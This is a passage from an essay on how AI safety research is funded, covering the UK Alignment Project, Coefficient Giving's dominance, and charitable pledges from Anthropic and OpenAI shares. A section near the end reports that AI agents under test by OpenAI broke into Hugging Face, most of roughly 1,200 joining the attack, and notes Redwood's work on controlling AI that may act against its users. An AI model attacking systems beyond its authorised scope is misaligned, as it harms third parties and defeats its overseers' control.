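The Institute spends most of its budget on its own work, but in July 2025 it opened a fund for outsiders, with just over £15 million (about $20 million) from several governments, companies and philanthropists. *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compared this with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy had given to technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. Transformer disclosed that Open Philanthropy was its main funder.

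Under the rules in the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, any university, company, nonprofit or independent team in the world could apply, subject to background checks. Reviewers judged a short first application on relevance, feasibility, originality, whether anybody could use the results, and whether the team was likely to deliver. Applicants who passed spent four weeks improving their proposals with a sponsor from the programme. A panel that did not include the sponsors then assessed the proposals, and each funder could also score them by its own criteria.

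The programme pays successful applicants monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones, and gives advances only in exceptional cases. A university can easily wait a month for payment, but an independent researcher with no savings may not be able to, so the programme was less open in practice than its rules suggest.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It had scheduled one week to screen them. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in 13 applications. By then, new partners had raised the total funding to £27 million, an average of about £450,000 per project.

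Some of the winners had no obvious connection with the field's early donors. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and incentives shape behaviour, and their project applies methods from that work to controlling AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, so that developers could better predict what kind of system training will produce.

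LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, also won a grant, for an AI system that proposes and checks hypotheses but has as little ability as possible to pursue its own aims. Bengio sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. This overlap resembles the one in the 2015 programme, where many winners had attended the conference that launched it, although advisers do not necessarily choose grants and few people are better qualified to do this research. A government fund still has this problem if it has to draw its experts from the same small field.

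OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the money, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud computing business also joined. The announcement, in February 2026, said a second round would open that summer. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the Institute expects to offer other academic grants. Any group that planned its hiring around the second round would have been disappointed, even though public backing had looked more dependable than a cryptocurrency fortune.

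### Schmidt Sciences and the companies' joint fund

In his September 2023 report, Hogarth quoted Eric Schmidt as saying that nobody in government could get AI right, and offered the taskforce as an answer. Schmidt's foundation, Schmidt Sciences, later joined the Alignment Project. Its own programme made 27 grants in 2025, averaging about $370,000, for basic research on AI safety. Schmidt Sciences is less focused on safety than Tallinn is, because it also funds work to make AI more capable, and only two of its staff work on safety.

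Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI formed the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and that autumn they set up the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropic partners, including Tallinn and the Packard Foundation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts the fund's total at over $10 million. The second cohort of 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals, received over $5 million. Recipients include SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm; a University of Illinois team that studies how well agents that operate a computer can break into other systems; and Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models.

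These tests are useful, and the companies need someone credible to do them. But the joint fund is small for four of the richest sponsors in the field. OpenAI's later contribution to the Alignment Project was worth about $7.5 million. A nonprofit that wanted to campaign for a pause would also be unwise to rely on these companies for money.

### The older foundations

Foundations that had spent decades on civil rights, labour and education entered the field with other priorities. On 1 November 2023 ten of them, including Ford, MacArthur, Packard and the Omidyar Network, announced more than $200 million to make AI serve the public interest. They wanted to protect democracy and rights, help workers, and make companies more accountable.

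Several of the same foundations launched a larger coalition, Humanity AI, in October 2025. The MacArthur Foundation says the coalition will provide more than $500 million in new funding over five years for the arts, labour, democracy, education and security. MacArthur also added $10 million in related grants of its own. If spread evenly, the $500 million is about $100 million a year, a quarter of what Coefficient Giving gave in 2025.

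Very little of this has visibly reached groups that work on catastrophic risk. The clearest example is the $450,000 that Packard, a member of both coalitions, gave the SAFE AI Forum Institute for its meetings of scientists. That is less than 0.1% of $500 million. The true share is probably higher, because some grants serve both purposes. Campos and Schiff note that people worried about discrimination and people worried about extinction often want the same things from companies, such as independent audits and more transparency. A grant for better auditing could help with either problem.

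These foundations already had staff who understood labour markets and elections, so they naturally treated AI as a new threat to causes they already supported. Funding work on catastrophic risk would have required new expertise and a new argument to their trustees, though it would have been in character for MacArthur, which had helped to pay for the 1991 task force on Soviet nuclear weapons.

### Fellows in Washington

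As funding grew, journalists began asking what donors gained from it. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that paid AI policy fellows to work in congressional offices, federal departments and think tanks. Critics told *Politico* that Open Philanthropy had close ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. They feared that its money would draw lawmakers' attention away from existing harms, such as biased software, and lead to licensing rules that only the largest companies could afford to follow.

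Horizon replied that it promoted no policy agenda and that Open Philanthropy had no part in choosing or placing the fellows. This answers the accusation that the donor was giving orders, but a funder can also gain influence by choosing to support a programme likely to attract people who share its concerns. Forbes India reports that Tuna and Moskovitz have tried to shape what AI companies do through research, policy advocacy and lobbying. The couple plainly wanted influence, but critics and defenders disagree about whether they wanted it for the public's benefit or their own.

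Their finances only modestly support the suspicion of self-interest. Neither the couple nor their foundation owns a stake in OpenAI. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million round in 2021 and still held the stake personally when *Politico* published its story. In early 2025 the couple moved it into a nonprofit vehicle, partly, Tuna said, to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". By that November it was worth about $500 million, or about 2% of the roughly $21 billion that they and their foundation held. The couple had also pledged to give away most of their fortune, so they would have had little reason to distort American law for the sake of this stake.

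The move did not entirely remove the conflict, because any profit will still fund their philanthropy. It also came more than a year after the criticism. Open Philanthropy disclosed Karnofsky's personal ties when it funded OpenAI in 2017. It would have been wiser to deal with Moskovitz's stake before paying for AI policy work in Washington.

*Politico* then reported in December 2023 that RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI. The order required companies to tell the government about their most powerful models. RAND defended its independence, and one of its studies supports that claim. In January 2024 a team led by Christopher Mouton found that people planning an imaginary biological attack did no better with chatbots than with the internet alone. A funder worried about AI and biological weapons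 would probably not have chosen that result.

The influence was also easily undone when Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. AI companies were using the same methods as Open Philanthropy. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and others helped pay for AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. It is therefore unfair to single out one donor, but the practice still raises concerns about how Congress gets its advice.

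Donors have also paid for journalism about AI. Transformer, one such publication, discloses its funding, so readers can at least take it into account. Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which is close to the AI safety movement, would spend $10 million by the end of 2027 on grants to newsrooms and other reporting projects. Many news organisations badly need money, so the grants may produce reporting that would not otherwise exist. They also give editors a reason to hesitate before investigating their funders.

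### The critics of the field's ideas

Some academics object more to the donors' beliefs than to their methods. Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, wrote in 2023 that AI safety was a "near-monoculture". Campos and Schiff partly blame the culture around LessWrong, which is fond of calculation and has its own standards of argument. They add that Open Philanthropy could express its strategic preferences and ideology through the many projects it funded.

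In 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the pursuit of human-level AI, and much of the work on its risks, to related movements including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to the far future. They argued that these movements inherited attitudes from eugenics and divert money from people whom AI already harms.

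The history is partly right, because MIRI's first supporters were largely transhumanists. But the origins of a belief do not show whether it is true, and Bengio and Hinton came to worry about AI after long careers in mainstream computer science. The claim that catastrophic risk has crowded out other concerns is also doubtful. Campos and Schiff report that government documents on AI strategy very commonly include large sections on ethics. In 2023, the older foundations promised $200 million, more than half of the $330 million that Open Philanthropy had given the field up to then.

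The charge of monoculture applies more to private donors than to the public programmes. The Alignment Project funded economists, physicists and cognitive scientists, and its board includes the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser as well as the head of Redwood Research. In the early years, a researcher who found LessWrong's culture off-putting had few other places to seek funding. By 2026 there were several, although most offered far more for technical research than for policy.

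### Regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules that govern it to its own advantage. Sacks thought Anthropic was frightening state governments into passing laws that would hurt smaller companies.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that his company preferred a single national standard and that the California law it had supported protected start-ups. Most of that law's duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This is a strong answer, since a company trying to harm small rivals would not normally support a rule that exempts them. Anthropic might still gain an ordinary commercial advantage if the law made customers trust it more than its larger competitors.

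Sacks was attacking a company, and his argument applies only weakly to nonprofits that own no AI products. Capture is a more convincing worry in Britain. The AI Security Institute tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both help fund its Alignment Project. When the UK government announced the Institute's new name in 2025, the announcement also included Amodei's hopes that his company's model, Claude, could help run public services. In October 2026 the two companies offered the government's new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models.

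None of this shows that the Institute has softened a test. The companies' contributions to the Alignment Project go to outside researchers, and the Treasury funds the Institute's own budget. But a government that wants cheap access to a company's products has a reason not to embarrass that company, and officials could act on that reason without any explicit agreement.

### Dependence on Good Ventures

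The field still depended on one couple despite the new money. Open Philanthropy, later renamed Coefficient Giving, supplied a little under 60% of the grants counted for 2023 and about 72% in 2025. If it had cut its giving by a fifth in 2025, the other seven funders in the count would have had to raise theirs by about half to make up the loss.

Those totals exclude government spending. The AI Security Institute's budget for 2025/26 was roughly $90 million, more than any private funder except Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025. However, the Institute spends most of that money on its own research, so a nonprofit that lost its main grant could not turn to it for running costs such as rent.

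The field depends on Coefficient's judgement as well as its money. In 2026 Coefficient had about 70 people working on AI safety, compared with 13 at Longview Philanthropy. Smaller funders with little time for research may treat a refusal from Coefficient as a warning, so a group could lose several grants because of one mistake by Coefficient's staff.

Grantees saw the risk in June 2024, when Good Ventures announced that it would withdraw from a handful of smaller areas. These included invertebrate and wild animal welfare, whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration, and some support for the rationalist community around LessWrong. Moskovitz explained that his attention and political capital were limited, as well as his money. Even a small grant might take a lot of time to defend if it was unusual.

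He was entitled to decide which causes he wanted to defend. But Open Philanthropy's staff had recommended work in these areas on its merits, and funding also turned out to depend on whether the couple were willing to be associated with it. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, lost Good Ventures' support and appealed to the public for money that winter. Groups in better standing with the couple could easily infer what to avoid.

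It is hard to find out how many groups censored themselves, since any that admitted it would risk the relationship they were trying to protect. Zvi describes the general problem without accusing Good Ventures. In his experience, having to keep justifying themselves to funders has a "severe warping effect" on people, who start choosing work that looks good to others. He can write freely partly because anonymous donors support him with essentially no conditions. He also criticises donors who fund a project only if it would otherwise collapse, because this rewards charities for putting their best work at risk and punishes those that protect it.

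Other donors have since filled some of the funding gaps. Longview now runs a fund for work on digital minds, and Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, supports research on the welfare of AI systems. Moskovitz's break with Lightcone was temporary, and in 2026 he was among the first funders of Lightcone Commons.

### The new name

In November 2025 Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. According to Forbes India, "co" refers to working with several donors and "efficient" to cost-effectiveness, while a coefficient in mathematics multiplies something else. Tuna wanted the organisation to be more than her and her husband's foundation. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, said he was building a resource "ready for the next set of donors".

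Other rich donors had already committed more than $200 million to its projects in 2025, among them Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and Lucy Southworth, who is married to Google's co-founder Larry Page. They helped to start two funds of over $100 million each. One tackles lead poisoning and had distributed $40 million by November 2025, including $17 million to trace the sources of lead in spices, ceramics and other goods. The other promotes economic growth and scientific progress. Neither fund is for AI safety, so at the time of the change these donors had not reduced the field's dependence on Good Ventures.

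Coefficient expected to give $1 billion to reducing catastrophic risks in 2026, a little over half of the total that private funders planned for AI safety. Its share has fallen from 72%, mostly because other funders are giving more, including the OpenAI Foundation and the donors whom Longview advises. If more donors give through Coefficient, its income will be safer, but the same staff will recommend the grants, so an AI safety group they have turned down would still need to find a funder with a different opinion.

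## 2025–2026: AI company wealth as a source of funds

By November 2026 the founders, staff and charitable arms of OpenAI and Anthropic had promised or set aside shares worth several hundred billion dollars for good causes. Private funders, by comparison, expected to give AI safety about $1.85 billion that year. An AI safety group that Coefficient Giving had turned down could soon seek money from these shares instead. That would be awkward, because groups that study the two companies may come to depend largely on money the companies made.

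Very little AI company wealth has reached AI safety organisations yet. A donor can pledge shares without handing them over, or put them in a fund that makes no grants for years, and the grants may then go to other causes, such as malaria nets. The table separates these stages. It values Anthropic's shares at $83, their price in the company's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to a photograph in KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

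| Source | Pledged | Set aside | Granted | Granted to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | 26% of OpenAI, worth $130–220 billion | $7.6 million in 2024; $40.5 million from one programme in 2025 | $1.95 million identified in 2024; no list for 2026 |
| Anthropic's seven founders | 80% of their shares, about $113 billion | Nothing announced | No total | No total |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Possibly more shares if the price rises | 5% of Anthropic, about $70 billion | No grants reported | No grants reported |
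| Anthropic's staff, with company matching | About $20 billion from staff | Over 550 million shares for matching, about $46 billion | No total | No total |

### The OpenAI Foundation

In 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must consider wider interests as well as those of its investors. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, received 26% of the shares. It can appoint the company's board, as Olson (2026) notes in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*.

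Observer valued the foundation's stake in OpenAI at around $130 billion in March 2026, and Olson still used that figure in October. That would make the whole company worth $500 billion, but investors had valued it at $852 billion in March. At their valuation, the stake would be worth about $220 billion, which is the figure AI Coachella Valley (2026) gives. The foundation would have to sell shares before it could spend the money, and OpenAI had not yet gone public when these estimates appeared.

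The foundation pledged $25 billion in October 2025 for health and "AI resilience". In March 2026 Bret Taylor, who chairs both the foundation and the company, said the foundation would invest at least $1 billion that year. At $1 billion a year, the pledge would take 25 years to spend. Taylor said health would be a major focus, and the plans also covered jobs and community programmes.

AI resilience is also a broad category that includes making models safer, protecting young users, and preparing for biological threats, whether natural or created with the help of AI. A project to keep chatbots from harming teenagers would qualify, although few AI safety organisations do that kind of work. So even a published total for resilience would not show how much had gone to AI safety.

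The foundation gave away only about $7.6 million in 2024, including $1 million for an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on "superalignment", OpenAI's term for controlling AI far more capable than people. In 2025 it gave $40.5 million to 208 nonprofits through a programme for community organisations, an average of about $195,000 each. Manifund's estimate of $250 million for AI safety in 2026 is more than 100 times the total of the two 2024 grants. The foundation may well have increased its giving that much, but nobody can check without a published list of grants.

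It has hired people who could spend such sums. Jacob Trefethen, who leads its life sciences work, was previously a managing director at Coefficient Giving. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the resilience programme. He knows the technology far better than most programme officers, but a nonprofit that wants to criticise OpenAI would have to ask one of the company's founders for money.

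### Anthropic's founders, fund and staff

Jared Kaplan recalls that when he and Dario Amodei were doctoral students, long before Amodei had much money to give away, they spent a car journey discussing which charities could do the most good. Amodei later left OpenAI and started Anthropic with Kaplan and five others in 2021.

All seven Anthropic founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity. The pledge is not legally binding, but outsiders can check its size using Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before it sells them shares. It lists what each founder held on 30 September. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reproduces the figures, which add up to 1.70 billion shares, including some stock options. At $83 each, these were worth about $141 billion, 80% of which is $113 billion. An Associated Press story carried by WFTV gives almost the same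 total, $112 billion. If all seven keep the pledge, each will still have about $4 billion at that price.

The pledge does not reserve the money for AI safety. According to the US Treasury secretary, one founder's gift is already going to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children.

Separately, Anthropic itself announced on 18 October 2026 that it would commit 5% of its shares to the Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. Sultan and Shah explain in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that the board may, but does not have to, add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value. Counting from the IPO price, the board could first do so at $124.50 a share, when another 2% would be worth about $42 billion.

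Anthropic chose to make the fund a limited liability company that it owns outright, instead of a charity. Anthropic says this structure will let the fund pay people directly as well as give to nonprofits. The structure also leaves Anthropic in charge of the money. In October, Anthropic had not yet disclosed how it would govern the fund, who could receive grants, or when, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*.

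Anthropic's fund is a firmer promise than the founders' pledge, but outside safety research may get little of it. Olson reports that the company's own research on safety and interpretability will mostly continue inside the business, and that the fund is for other kinds of giving. Anthropic's main example is the effect of AI on jobs. In the announcement quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*, the company says it had already committed $200 million to this subject and that "bolder approaches may be needed".

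Employees are a better prospect because they choose their own charities. Anthropic adds three shares for every share that early staff give, and one for every share that newer staff give. Roughly half of its 5,300 employees take part. The company has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges that staff made before 30 September, according to its filing with the US financial regulator.

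Reports of how much Anthropic's IPO could direct to charity disagree mostly because they add up different things at different prices. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* relays estimates by the technology site TechCrunch of $23 billion from employees and $53 billion from the company. Adding $80 billion for the Public Benefit Fund gives the $156 billion in the headline. That total excludes the founders' pledge and uses a price of about $95 a share, reached after the listing. The Associated Press figure of $112 billion covers only the founders, at $83 a share. Olson wrote before the IPO and assumed that Anthropic would be worth $2 trillion, so he values the fund at $100 billion.

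Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will serve public purposes. The founders' pledge is about 8% and the fund is 5%, which leaves around 7% for staff gifts and matching. The shares TechCrunch counted for staff gifts and matching come to less than 5%. The difference may be due to rounding or to matches the company has already paid.

### What a matched gift is worth

If an early Anthropic employee gives $1 million in shares to a safety charity, the company adds shares worth $3 million, so the charity receives $4 million. The same gift from a newer employee would bring the charity $2 million, because Anthropic would add only $1 million.

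The company gives its part in Class N stock, which carries almost no voting rights and generally turns into ordinary shares when the holder sells it to an outsider. The charity therefore holds about 48,000 shares rather than cash. If the share price halves before the charity sells, the employee's gift falls to $500,000 and the total, still four times the gift, falls from $4 million to $2 million.

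The charity may also have to wait because of a lock-up, an agreement that stops insiders from selling their shares for a set period after a listing so that they do not all sell at once. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, which cites the prospectus.

| When | Shares that holders may release |
|---|---|
| First trading day | Up to 316 million |
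| By the 76th day after the prospectus | About 1.6 billion in total |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 annual results | Up to 1.7 billion more |
| After the first-quarter 2027 results, or on the 180th day if that comes sooner | Up to 3 billion more |

The early releases cover staff, directors other than the founders, and some other shareholders. The 180th day falls in mid-May 2027. The Associated Press found that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares before the spring.

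If the employee can transfer only a tenth of her shares now, and the match arrives with each part of the gift, the charity gets $400,000 at once. If the share price then halves before she can transfer the rest, that part brings in $1.8 million instead of $3.6 million, for a total of $2.2 million. If the charity had hired researchers expecting $4 million, it would face a milder version of the trouble that FTX's grantees had in 2022.

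The release of locked-up shares could itself contribute to a fall in the share price. The release due by May is more than three times the 825 million shares in the IPO, and the prospectus warns that even the expectation of such sales could lower the price.

Some employees had an earlier chance to sell shares. In May 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares of anyone who had worked there for at least two years, up to $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The company was then worth $61.5 billion, and it later listed at $1.5 trillion, about 24 times as much. An employee who sold and donated the proceeds helped a charity 18 months sooner but gave up most of that rise. Waiting would have raised more money, but a charity can't go back and do the research it missed, and donors can't count on another 24-fold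 rise.

### The $40 billion forecasts

In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the valuations of leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year to intended philanthropy. In September Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, put the figure at roughly $40 billion, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends in a year. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, stresses that Berger's figure was a model's projection and depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. Anthropic has since listed its shares.

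Both figures cover giving to every cause. They also estimate yearly giving from shareholdings, which requires a guess about how fast people will give. At the IPO price, Anthropic's four sources of money come to about $250 billion. The OpenAI Foundation's stake would raise the total to between $380 billion and $470 billion. If share prices stayed the same, that would fund $40 billion of giving a year for about nine to twelve years.

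The forecasts are therefore plausible if these donors plan to spend nearly everything within about a decade. If they spent 5% a year, roughly the minimum for American private foundations, they would give $19–24 billion. The forecasters also had other AI companies in mind, but the pace of giving matters at least as much as the number of companies.

Rich people in technology have tended to give slowly. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, thinks that few of them have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects the dangers and promise of AI to make this generation give more urgently. Adam Nash also expects them to give quickly. His company, Daffy, provides donor-advised funds and works with Anthropic, so he has close contact with these donors and also profits when they open accounts.

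Those accounts make the statistics harder to trust. A gift to a donor-advised fund counts as a donation immediately, even if no working charity receives the money for years. Observer found that the foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife Lori reported $126 million in grants in 2024. About $82 million of it went to a donor-advised fund, whose public filings do not show where the Huangs' money goes next.

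Nobody has a good forecast of AI safety's share. AI safety received 10% of effective altruism's grants in 2019. The same share of $40 billion would be $4 billion a year, more than twice the total that private funders planned for 2026. If 1% went to safety, the field would gain $400 million a year, about as much as Coefficient gave it in 2025. Whether the share is 1% or 10% affects the amount far more than whether one uses Ransohoff's forecast or Berger's.

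TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest that much of the Anthropic money will go to effective altruist groups and AI safety research. But AI companies and their leaders also give to causes other than AI safety. Sam Altman's best-known gift is $14 million towards a study of what poor Americans did with $1,000 a month. Anthropic and the Gates Foundation have committed $200 million to programmes that use Claude to screen vaccines and help farmers. Anthropic has also given $50 million to the city of San Francisco and, according to Fortune (2026), has promised $10,000 and free use of Claude to each of at least 400 nonprofits that host its fellows.

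### Preparing for the money

Charities outside AI safety have made some of the most practical preparations for a rise in donations. GiveDirectly sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, so if donations rose suddenly, a shortage of phones among recipients could limit how much it can send. It found investors for a supply chain that can deliver many more handsets, at about $15 each. Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July, partly because it expected much more money to follow for that kind of work.

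Safety research is harder to expand because it depends mainly on people who can do it. Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that matches funders with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". The British government's Alignment Project would have spent £360 million, or about $480 million, if it had funded all of its roughly 800 applicants at its average of £450,000, including those its reviewers thought hopeless. That is less than an eighth of the $4 billion a year that a 10% share would bring.

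More people would apply if there were more money. The field had almost no trained researchers in 2014 and now has thousands of aspiring ones, partly because donors paid for fellowships and courses. That took about a decade, but the new money could arrive within months. If it arrives faster than new researchers, groups will bid against each other and the AI companies for the same staff, and donors will pay more for the same research.

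Funders can cope with the shortage of grantmakers by making larger grants. In 2026 Coefficient made its largest grant for technical AI safety, committing up to $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit working on alignment. Investigating one grant of that size takes far less staff time than judging 1,000 grants of $160,000. But a mistake about Resolution would waste as much money as mistakes about all 1,000 smaller projects.

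Safety organisations can also spend a great deal of money on computing power without hiring many new people. By mid-May 2026 the Huangs had given universities and nonprofits $108.3 million worth of computing time for science and AI research. They bought it from CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips and has Nvidia as a major investor. Safety researchers need large computers to study large models, but much of the money donors spend on them will go straight back to the AI industry.

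Groups must also find the donors. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, has met a couple of Anthropic employees but thinks his contacts with philanthropic advisers may matter more. He expects that anyone who can find a future billionaire's phone number will call it, and he has tried to be "gentle and slow and respectful". The same reasoning applies to safety groups and favours those that advisers already know. Berger says Coefficient might grow a lot but should leave plenty of room for other funders. That will depend partly on how many new donors want to hire their own staff.

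### Redwood Research and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked Redwood Research and METR, the nonprofit formerly called ARC Evals, to investigate. METR reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. Stan writes that Redwood, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their users, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

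The investigation is good evidence that donations to this field can pay for something useful. When a company needed outsiders who could make sense of 1,200 misbehaving agents, people with the right skills were already available, and someone else had paid to train them. Few of Coefficient's grants have been so visibly useful.

The investigation is also a fair test of Redwood's independence. Redwood did not depend on OpenAI for its running costs, and Moskovitz and Tuna own no part of the company. But OpenAI chose its investigators, and a group that hopes to be invited again has a reason to soften its criticism. Investigators inside a company also depend on it for access to records. A funder cannot remove either problem by giving more money.

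The couple's Anthropic stake creates a less obvious conflict of interest, because a damning report on OpenAI could help its rival Anthropic. At the stake's value in November 2025, a 1% rise in Anthropic's worth would have added $5 million to it, all for charity. That gain seems unlikely to make anyone distort an investigation, but the stake has presumably become much more valuable since.

Stan concludes more broadly that independent scrutiny of the most advanced AI "is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else. The remark does not yet describe Redwood's grant, since most of Moskovitz's fortune began with Facebook, not with OpenAI or Anthropic. Facebook's parent company, Meta, also builds AI models, so the difference is smaller than it sounds. Stan's remark may prove accurate over the next few years.

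### Conflicts of interest

A charity that expects to receive 100,000 Anthropic shares would have $8.3 million at the IPO price. If it published a finding about Claude that lowered the share price by 10%, those shares would be worth $830,000 less. Its staff can work out that loss and know that their donors can too, so they may feel pressure not to publish even if nobody at Anthropic threatens or contacts them.

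The money would also be least reliable after an AI catastrophe, when the work would be most needed. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, Anthropic told investors that such an event could cause damage too large for it to insure. Governments would then want independent investigators, but the shares meant to fund them would collapse.

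A charity can solve part of the problem by selling donated assets as soon as it receives them. MIRI did this with cryptocurrency in 2021, and a charity that does the same with Anthropic shares no longer has to worry about their price. But it can't sell shares that an employee has only promised, and the lock-up means that many charities will wait months to receive them.

Defenders of the new money can also point out that the more than 2,000 Anthropic employees in the matching scheme may choose causes that their managers dislike. An early employee who thinks the company is reckless could give to one of its critics, and Anthropic would have to add three times as much. This is a real protection, and one that most companies would not accept, but people who think their employer is reckless tend to leave. A research group that tests models will probably find donors among the staff more easily than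 a group that wants to shut the company down.

Another reply is that people who give away most of their shares have less to gain from a high price. Giving away shares does reduce their financial gain, though $4 billion is still a considerable incentive, but it has less effect on their power. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the founders jointly control a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. They will keep that share however much they give away.

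Employees can even gain votes by pledging stock to charity. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that staff hold a class of shares that have no financial value but carry votes on a few special matters. They hold these shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged. Together with the founders, they can overrule the trust that normally elects most of the board. A decent argument for this is that it gives a say to people who have shown they care about something besides their own wealth. It also means that a pledge gives the donor influence over an AI company, so it is not a pure sacrifice.

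Charities get no such influence, because the shares that Anthropic gives them as a match and those in the Public Benefit Fund carry almost no votes. A safety group can therefore take the money without becoming responsible for Anthropic's conduct, but it cannot use its shares to improve it.

Moskovitz and Tuna gave up any personal profit when they moved their stake to a nonprofit vehicle. They have not named the vehicle, so outsiders cannot tell how many shares it still holds or when it sells them. Publishing its holdings and sale dates would have little downside for the couple. Selling the shares in 2025 would have removed the conflict completely, but other charities would have missed out on any later gains.

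The Astralis Foundation goes further by refusing all such money, a policy that is easy to explain and check. A group that adopts it will forgo more money each year if AI fortunes grow as Ransohoff and Berger expect, and may lose researchers to less scrupulous rivals. A compromise would be to limit how much of a group's income can come from people at any one company, on the model of the American public support test. A group that took a fifth of its budget from Anthropic's staff could survive losing their donations if it offended them.

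Anthropic has promised that the shares in its fund will not pay for lobbying or political contributions. The promise does not cover gifts by founders or employees, and the money has become a political issue anyway. Olson reports that the Trump White House has sharply criticised effective altruism, and that Taylor Budowich, a former official there, searched for embarrassing beliefs among Anthropic's leaders. He found a 2010 guest post on GiveWell's blog in which Amodei, explaining his donation for the previous year, called an adult's death "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death". Charities that compare ways of saving lives routinely make such judgements. A safety group that takes Anthropic money and wants to be heard in Washington should still expect someone to use the quotation against it.
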